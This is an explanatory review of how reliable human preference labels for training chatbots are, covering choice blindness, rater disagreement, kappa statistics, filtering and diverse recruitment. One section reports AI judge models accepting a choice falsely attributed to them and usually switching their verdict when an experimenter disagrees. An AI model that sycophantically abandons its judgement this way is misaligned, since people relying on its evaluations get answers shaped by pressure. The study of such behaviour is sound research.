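*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose between two faces and then received the one they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

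Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. For each participant, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

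One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose the explanation based on the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

The swap came after the participant had made the choice, so in a real project the correct label would already be in the dataset. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. Wu later reversed labels deliberately to measure the effect on reward models, but the swaps in this experiment reversed none. They test memory and justification more directly than they test the label. A person can have good reasons for choosing an answer and still forget its wording a moment later, especially when the topic doesn't matter to them and the other answer is no longer on the screen.

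The 91% may also be too high an estimate of how often people failed to notice a swap. AI raters counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not the answer they had chosen, so a participant who merely criticised the answer counted as unaware. Altogether, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine described them in a questionnaire at the end without having objected to any, and some of the written reasons fitted the answer originally chosen. Some pairs may also have contained quite similar answers, because Wu excluded only those whose wording differed very little.

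The experiment casts more doubt on the reasons that raters give. Wu's participants wrote reasons for choices they had not made, and these were similar in length to their other reasons and took about as long to write. Asking raters for reasons may help show what a label means, and the researchers who had raters compare long AI-written reports did so, but a plausible explanation does not prove that the rater had that reason when choosing.

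### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI models because developers increasingly use such models as raters. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always pointed out the mistake, and accepted it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time, more often when their first choice differed from the human label.

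The AI models had an advantage over the human participants because they could look up their first reply in the conversation, while people had to remember their choice. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without an explanation, four of them accepted mistakes significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every mistake, so some evidently don't need to see their earlier reasons to notice one.

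Models changed their choices much more often when the experimenter openly disagreed than when the experimenter calmly misstated what they had chosen. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error affected the other two. The result is consistent with the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found in chatbots. However, nobody normally argues with an AI judge while it works, so the result provides little evidence about its ordinary labels. The models are also older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026.

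### Scores against comparisons

Another test, similar to Lichtenstein and Slovic's with gambles, is to ask about the same answers in two ways. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, did this with answers from a small language model. Human raters scored individual answers from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scoring answer in each pair had also won the comparison.

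The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. If they had been unrelated but had produced the same numbers of wins and ties, they would have differed on about 67%, so they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. But in most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The higher-scoring answer lost the comparison in only 14.2% of all pairs. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one about two-thirds of the time.

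Ties are common on a seven-point scale, particularly because the raters gave many answers a perfect 7. A person can consider two answers excellent and still prefer one of them. Some of the reversals may also reflect disagreement between people. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the raters who compared the answers liked a dense one, while those who scored it marked it down for being dense.

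Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, dealt with this problem by having the same people do both tasks. They gave 33 students on a graduate computer science course 40 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. The students scored every answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between the two.

The students' scores and choices agreed, including on ties, 60% of the time (kappa 0.50) and produced opposite winners 12% of the time. Two different students who both did the choosing task agreed 59% of the time and picked opposite winners 19% of the time. Changing the form of the question therefore produced about as many mismatches as changing the person, but fewer reversals.

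The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could apply one idea of it when scoring and another when comparing. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. But no student did the same task twice, so some of the mismatch between scores and comparisons may come from the passage of time.

Whether people score answers or compare them can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from an AI rater, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the improvement was 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained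 one.

### Asking the same question again

The most direct test is to have raters judge the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a small test like this. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

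| First judgement | Preferred the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The other 32% includes ties as well as reversals, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same. Even so, 68% seems low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially since the researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but with ten people and 75 comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

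Because of the gap, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Developers who reduce graded choices to a winner and a loser can't do this.

People can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs a second time, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. All 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity were within one point of the original, and 16 were identical. Ratings of similarity in meaning and in form were even more consistent. The raters may have remembered some pairs, since the repeats came in the same round. They also had written definitions and worked examples, and judging similarity did not require them to decide what they value.

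### Steady groups and unsteady people

Studies that report very high reliability often measure whether a group's average comes out the same, rather than whether each person repeats their answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers with advertising placed in different ways. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. Reliability between the halves was 0.975 when the advertising was labeled and 0.966 when it was not, where 1 would be perfect.

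*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a similar result for judgements of probability. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. With another 30 people and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97.

Neither study had the same person answer twice, and a group's overall split can hold steady while many of its members change their answers. Suppose 100 people each choose answer A three times in four, more or less at random. About 75 will choose A in each of two rounds, but about 37 or 38 of the 100 will have switched answers between rounds. A steady split may be good enough for training a reward model on pooled labels, since that requires only the overall 75%.

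But pooling works only if the switching is balanced, and the kind of strain Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could unbalance it. For instance, if rested raters choose A 80% of the time and strained raters 60%, an even mix of the two chooses A 70% of the time. However many of these labels the developer collects, a reward model fitted to them learns a gap of 0.85 points instead of the 1.39 it would learn from rested raters alone.

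### Weak preferences

A defender of RLHF can accept most of these findings and still call the labels preferences. A person who orders tea three times out of four prefers tea, even though they sometimes order coffee. Similarly, a rater who picks answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for it. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this variation. Such a rater would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a fairly low repeat rate is to be expected.

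Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a preference like this can be defensible, but they object that the model treats two other cases the same way. In the first, the rater has no preference. If such raters guess at random, they do limited harm, like raters who click carelessly. In the second, the choice depends on something the chatbot shouldn't learn from, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers. A rater with no view who picks the left-hand answer 75% of the time will seem to prefer A if A is always on the left. Shuffling the order solves that problem, but using one wording throughout a project leaves the effects of wording in the data.

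Asking raters the same question twice cannot always separate these cases. Leaving ties aside, 68% of raters would repeat their answer if 36% had firm views and the rest guessed, as in the earlier example, but also if every rater had a weak preference and followed it 80% of the time. A third round would not help, because 52% of raters would give the same answer all three times in both cases. The results would start to differ only with a fourth round, after which 24% of raters would have given each answer twice if most were guessing, compared with 15% if all had weak preferences.

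Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, enough to identify some people who click at random. But with 20 repeats, a rater who guesses will match their earlier choices about 10 times, and a rater with a 75% chance of preferring the same response each time will match 12 or 13 times, a difference that luck could easily produce. Across all 500 repeats, the expected numbers of matches are 250 and about 312, a difference large enough to show whether raters as a group are doing more than guessing.

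## Why raters disagree with one another

When two raters compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they pick different winners about three times in ten. Some disagreement would occur even if everyone wanted the same thing, because the same person may choose differently when asked twice. Raters may also make mistakes, understand the question differently, or have different tastes.

How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. If raters really do value different things, the developer could personalise the chatbot, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The developer should instead fix the question if raters understood it differently.

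### Agreement rates and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can look high even when the raters share very little. Suppose that two people compare a new chatbot with an old one on 100 prompts:

| | Rater 2 picks new | Rater 2 picks old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks new | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Rater 1 picks old | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

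They agree on 65 + 5 = 70 prompts. But two people who each picked the new chatbot 80% of the time at random would both pick it on 64% of prompts and both pick the old one on 4%, so chance alone would give 68%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06

The kappa of 0.06 is barely above 0, the level expected by chance. If each rater had picked each chatbot 50 times, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40. Despite the low kappa, both raters clearly prefer the new chatbot. They hardly agree, though, on which prompts the old one handled better.

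### Published figures

Published agreement rates are easy to misread because some compare raters with one another and others with researchers. The table includes two newer projects, RMB and MT-Bench. *RMB* (2024), which presents a test for reward models, used students as raters. For MT-Bench, described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. *Rating Roulette* (2025) later calculated how well they agreed.

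| Source | People compared | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater with rater | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater with researcher | 73% overall, 77% on one subset |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher with researcher | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate group of raters | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Rater with researcher | about 63% |
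| *RMB* | Rater with rater, helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Rater with rater, harmlessness | 86% |
| *Rating Roulette* | Rater with rater, MT-Bench | 82.7% |

Anthropic's 63% can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 72.6%, because Anthropic measured how often raters agreed with researchers, while InstructGPT measured how often raters agreed with one another. Anthropic's figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected these were a poor sample, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the rest of the data. The closest rater-to-rater figure for Anthropic's data is the 59% agreement that Dsouza and Kovatchev found among their students. Those students could also declare a tie, which makes chance agreement less likely, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40.

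The difficulty of the pairs matters too. In the Reddit study, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. MT-Bench's models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so some of its pairs probably had an obvious winner. Agreement on MT-Bench was still only 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle any number of raters. In a small test with three online raters on each of 50 pairs, *SHARD* (2026) found a similar kappa of 0.48 for helpfulness.

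Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single raters. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been random error that averaged out. But agreement would also rise if the researchers shared the majority's taste.

### Agreement before and after filtering

Some datasets show much higher agreement because their makers removed disputed labels. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which at least three people scored each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities. Agreement on helpfulness (kappa) was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest scores for each answer, and had the labelling company remove raters who often disagreed with others. Dropping the answers that were still disputed raised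 it to 0.791, by which point about half of all the labels had been removed.

These weighted kappas count each disagreement by the square of its size. A four-point gap on the scale counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap, so removing a few large gaps makes a big difference to kappa.

Keeping only the labels closest to one another can also create agreement. If five people choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three will always match, so keeping three matching labels produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, and most HelpSteer2 answers had only three raters. But the team added two more raters for the answers on which the first three disagreed widely.

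In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared the same answers directly. Similar filtering, which removed outlying labels and widely disputed pairs, raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. A reward model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test in which every pair has a designated better answer, compared with 92.3 for one trained on the unfiltered data.

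Whether to remove raters who disagree with the others depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne argues that agreement is a suitable check when raters apply the developer's standard or report on matters of fact. When they represent the preferences of a population, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and removing the dissenters would hide some of the preferences the developer wanted to learn about.

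### How many pairs are disputed

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual raters' labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 pairs that the public version leaves out. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers, chose one or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer in a pair its own score, so the researchers counted a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

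*Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?* defines preferences as diverging when raters chose opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened in 39% of answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

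A pair counts toward the 39% if even one rater disagrees with the others, so raters need not have been evenly split on all those pairs. Even if each rater independently had a 90% chance of choosing the same answer, four raters would disagree on 34% of pairs and three raters on 27%. MultiPref's higher figure may therefore partly reflect its larger number of raters per pair.

### Ten causes of disagreement

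Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disputed pairs and identified ten likely causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The last two columns give the share of disputed pairs in each dataset.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
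| Style | Verbosity | Whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two regional hot pots, compared feature by feature or under separate headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
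| Refusals | Safety | One answer rejects physical discipline for pets and the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One answer says a garbled sum can't be evaluated and the other tries to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | One answer refuses to help design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other welcomes the idea | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Both answers resist the premise that Latinos are privileged, one more directly | 20% | 0% |
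| Errors | Errors in an answer | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, one answer offers a method for finding primes instead | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so each column adds up to about 160%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not raters' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of disagreements.

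The two raters of the "Jabberwocky" recipes may have disagreed because their tastes differ, without either making a mistake. Differences in taste could also explain why the WebGPT raters favoured longer answers only slightly, since opposite tastes would largely cancel out.

But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. Someone who chose the 53-word necklace answer may like brevity, or may have skimmed the long answer and missed its best advice. Either way, the disagreement would be classed under verbosity. The "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, and no category covers raters who misread or clicked carelessly. If one rater notices a false claim and another misses it, they disagree because of a rater's mistake, even if the answers also differ in length. This could easily happen in MultiPref, where two of the four raters on each pair had a graduate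 degree in the relevant subject and two were ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

The sorting also covered only disputed pairs. Almost any two chatbot answers differ in length or layout, so a reader who looks for such a difference will usually find one. To link verbosity to disagreement, someone would have to sort the undisputed pairs in the same way, ideally without knowing which pairs were disputed. If 40% of the undisputed pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would explain very little of the disagreement.

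The samples were also small. The researchers developed the list using 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, so the 38% figure for verbosity could be off by nearly 10 percentage points either way from sampling error alone. Three of them then tested the list by sorting 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about which causes applied to a pair.

HelpSteer2's scores give another reason to doubt that taste explains most of the disagreement. In the first round of collection, kappa was 0.472 for correctness and 0.465 for helpfulness, almost the same. If taste explained most of the disagreement, raters should have agreed much more on correctness than on helpfulness, although rating correctness also takes some judgement about what an answer may leave out. Some raters may have marked an answer as incorrect because they disliked it overall, much as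 Hosking and colleagues' raters reported extra errors in answers to the wrong question.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a rival explanation. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Because they are then answering different questions, their labels can differ even if they would agree on each question separately.

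Suppose a user has failed a driving test for the third time and asks what to do. Answer A explains the most common faults, and answer B is kind and encouraging. Two raters might agree that A is more informative and B is kinder, yet choose different winners because they understand "helpful" differently. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, this disagreement might be classified under underspecified prompts or differences in style.

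Several studies found better agreement on narrower questions, as this explanation would predict. In *Athena* (2024), a study of AI agents, three raters reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76 on whether an agent had acted safely but only 0.44 on whether it had been helpful. The researchers attributed the lower figure to the lack of a shared definition of helpfulness. The *RMB* raters also agreed more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. But the safety questions may have been easier, and *RMB*'s agreement rates are not corrected for chance.

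The rise in HelpSteer2's kappa from 0.465 to 0.706 also fits this explanation, since the team had told raters how to judge helpfulness when a prompt was unclear. But the team also removed labels and raters in the same period, so the contribution of the clearer instructions is unknown.

Raters may also disagree because they must choose between two answers when they find both acceptable. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that two people agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement on which of two answers was better was only 72%, counting half a point when just one of them called it a tie.

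Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They gave 20 Malaysian participants three answers per prompt and let them accept as many as they liked. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them. The researchers see this as agreement that a forced choice would hide. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The count is therefore weak evidence of shared views, though it confirms that people often accept more than one answer. To illustrate why, the researchers cite the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

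Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the task affects which answers raters disagree about. When their students switched from comparing answers to scoring them, the lists of items with strong disagreement had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists. The answers were equally long and equally correct in both tasks, so features of the text can't fully explain the disagreement. But each item had only two raters, so chance also affected which items were on the lists.

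### What raters give as their reasons

Raters' written explanations give more direct evidence of what they were thinking. For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters explained each choice, usually in about four sentences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used an AI model to check which qualities the explanations mentioned. It found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4% and verbosity in 23.6%, but stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour in only 5.9%.

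This result may understate the role of taste, which appears larger in the table of causes. The researchers analysed only one explanation per pair, always from a rater who agreed with the overall verdict, so the dissenters' reasons are missing. The guidelines also told raters to put following instructions first and correctness second, and raters may have given the reasons they knew the project wanted. Wu's participants wrote plausible reasons even for choices they had never made.

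The percentages also depend on the method. A search for common keywords found correctness mentioned in only 12.9% of the same explanations. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a keyword search of a newer dataset found correctness mentioned in 49.4% of explanations and verbosity in 31.2%.

The full HelpSteer2-Preference data would allow a better test, because it contains 24,698 explanations, or nearly three per pair. Researchers could compare the opposing reasons for each disputed pair. If one rater calls response A more accurate and another says the same of response B, at least one is probably mistaken. If one praises A's detail and the other B's brevity, they may differ in taste or in which quality they think the task calls for.

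### Telling taste from interpretation

Asking raters to judge the same items again can show whether they differ in a lasting way. If they match their own earlier choices 90% of the time but other people's only 70%, they really do differ. If both figures are 70%, the disagreement may just be inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues note that this comparison can't separate taste from interpretation, because people can be consistent in both.

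Narrower questions can help show why raters disagree. Raters could say which answer about the driving test is more informative, which is kinder, which is more helpful, and which they would rather receive themselves. If they disagree only about which is more helpful, they probably interpret "helpful" differently. A difference in taste is more likely if they also disagree about which answer they would rather receive. MultiPref already has separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so researchers could at least check whether raters who chose opposite winners agreed on which answer was more truthful.

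With enough raters, researchers can also test for measurement invariance, which is whether a question measures the same thing in different groups (*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, 2025). They compare raters who are about equally strict overall and look for questions that one group still answers differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this with human and AI raters of hate speech. Its statistical model estimates each rater's general severity, then adds a correction for each question. A correction near zero means the AI model answers the question as its general severity would predict. The researchers concluded from the largest corrections that AI models took the more severe questions more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

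A similar test on preference data could show that two groups of raters use "helpful" differently, but not what either group takes it to mean. To find that out, an interviewer could ask a rater to explain a choice immediately after making it, then give them the project's definition of "helpful" and offer the same choice again. A rater who switches probably understood the word differently from the project. If they switch but say they would still rather receive the answer they first chose, their taste also differs from what the definition favors.

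## What changes when raters are recruited for diversity

If people want different things from a chatbot, the labels depend partly on whom the developer hires. The early teams hired raters who wrote well, worked reliably or agreed with the researchers. The teams learned about the raters' backgrounds mainly from optional surveys.

### Who the early raters were

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the roughly 40 people who rated answers for InstructGPT, and 19 responded. Seventeen had a university degree, about three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. The researchers write that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so their screening test asked candidates for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

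Stiennon and colleagues report that the raters in OpenAI's earlier Reddit study were more likely to be White and American. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues used about 30 regular raters, roughly half from Upwork and half US-based MTurk workers with a "Masters" qualification.

A pool of raters can resemble the population even if most of the data comes from a few of them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US workers whom Anthropic paid to provoke chatbots into bad behaviour. Of these, 79% were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, though 66% had a degree, twice the national share. But about 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, so the make-up of the whole group is a poor guide to who wrote most of the data.

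Google's *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early chatbot model, reports that too many of its raters were aged 25 to 34 and that the raters may not reflect the chatbot's users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that many preference judgements still come from very few people, sometimes employees of the developer.

None of this shows that other raters would have chosen differently. To find that out, researchers have to put similar questions to a wider range of people.

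### Four projects that recruited more widely

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports people's judgments of the safety of conversations in which someone had tried to provoke LaMDA. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India. For the other part, which has 350 conversations, the researchers wanted equal numbers of Americans in 12 groups, formed from three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe. Among the 104 raters whose work the researchers kept, the four main racial groups were about the same size, but 49 raters belonged to Gen Z.

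Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a site for paid studies. They matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from AI. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". No guidelines defined a good answer. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

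*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey and a dataset from Meta. For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the dataset, Community Alignment, a labelling platform paid different people in the same countries $28 to $90 an hour to pick the best of four answers. About two-thirds of their choices were in languages other than English.

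OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a set of prompts on which reasonable people might differ. About a third of the participants were in the United States. OpenAI wanted to compare their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

| Dataset | People | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123 recruited, 104 kept | 36,400 overall safety verdicts |
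| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 scored answers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 choices |
| Collective alignment | about 1,000 | rankings for 5 to 20 prompts each |

### Group averages and individual views

Groups can differ on average while their members also differ widely from one another. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analysed both parts of DICES, gives an example in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies enthusiastically that it will be there when they return. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters.

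That is a large gap, but a rater's race is still a poor guide to that rater's verdict. Seven of the Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe, and nine of the White raters did. If "unsure" is counted as "safe", verdicts matched in 56% of pairs of Black raters, 52% of pairs of White raters, and 45% of pairs with one Black and one White rater. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so most of the other conversations probably divided the groups less.

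Across the dataset, Homan and colleagues found strong effects from combinations of traits, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Adding the average effect of ethnicity to the average effect of gender would therefore give the wrong estimate for these women. Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to more harmful conversations, but there were only ten of them.

PRISM participants differed in both the topics they raised and the answers they preferred. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and women raised gender issues more than men did. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between people's backgrounds and their topics, and 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people from different backgrounds often asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants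 opened with some version of "Does God exist?" Even when the question was the same, individuals differed in which answers they preferred.

In Meta's survey, each person saw 20 everyday prompts, most with answers written to reflect opposing values. These answers varied along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. In every country, most people's average choices were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values, so a chatbot tuned to the average Brazilian, for example, would not suit many Brazilians.

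Some of this spread is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven for each if they were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers to seven prompts, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1, would average at least 0.2 away from 0.5 about a quarter of the time. The survey is good evidence that people choose differently, but weaker evidence of how many hold lasting views at either end.

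*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the successor to OpenAI's study, compares a crowd's preferences with those of its individual members. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers combined these ratings into scores for new answers, then had 982 people rank three answers per prompt. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair just over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

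So the crowd's combined criteria describe the crowd better than they describe a typical member. Some of that gap may come from random errors that averaging removes. All three answers were also versions of one that earlier participants had ranked highest, so individuals may have had little to choose between.

### How much demographic traits explain

A group difference can be large and still account for little of the variation in labels. In the lynching example, race explains about 11% of the variance in the verdicts of the 48 Black and White raters, and the rest is variation within the two groups.

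*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) estimates how much annotators' demographic traits mattered across a whole dataset, though the task was labelling sexism in tweets. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. A difference in odds like this changes the chance of a label most when the tweet is borderline. If a White annotator had a 50% chance of applying the label, a Black annotator would have about an 85% chance, but if the White annotator's chance were 1%, the Black annotator's would be only about 5%.

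The study attributes 92% of the variance to the tweets themselves. The other 8% includes everything left unexplained as well as the effect of demographic traits, so those traits could account for at most 8%. This share depends on the mix of texts. Raters' backgrounds can make little difference in obvious cases, but they can matter more in conversations like PRISM's about abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. The 8% figure shouldn't be applied to chatbot answers, for which few such estimates exist.

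*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring things about individuals from group averages. The researchers added information about annotators' groups to a model that predicts each annotator's labels, and concluded that the variation in labels goes well beyond demographics. What a study finds may also depend on which traits its datasets record. All the datasets in *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why labels vary, include age and gender, but only one includes annotators' moral values.

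### Whether the choice of raters changes the winning model

Even modest differences between people can change how models with similar scores rank. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models using all participants' scores, then again using subsets of participants. Compared with the full ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

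Some of these moves may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the models' scores varied considerably from draw to draw, and collective preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten. Topics mattered too. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. GPT models also did much worse in PRISM than on Arena, perhaps because the people, the questions or both were different.

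The researchers then asked what would happen if a panel picked one model for everybody, and found that smaller panels more often picked a model that suited the population less well. This can happen without any demographic skew. If 60% of people prefer model A to model B, a random panel of 10 has a 17% chance of having a majority for B, compared with less than 2% for a panel of 100.

The make-up of the panel also mattered. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited Americans as a whole less well than the models picked by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse for people who were not White, a loss that an average over a mostly White population can hide.

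No choice of panel would have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared alongside three random others, people chose it 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half.

In DICES, Google's safety experts, who also write rater guidelines, disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts labeled the conversation unsafe and the majority labeled it safe. A developer that replaced its experts with a broad sample of the public would therefore get more permissive labels, at least on similar conversations. DICES can't show whether raters' backgrounds change a ranking of chatbots, because one chatbot produced all the conversations.

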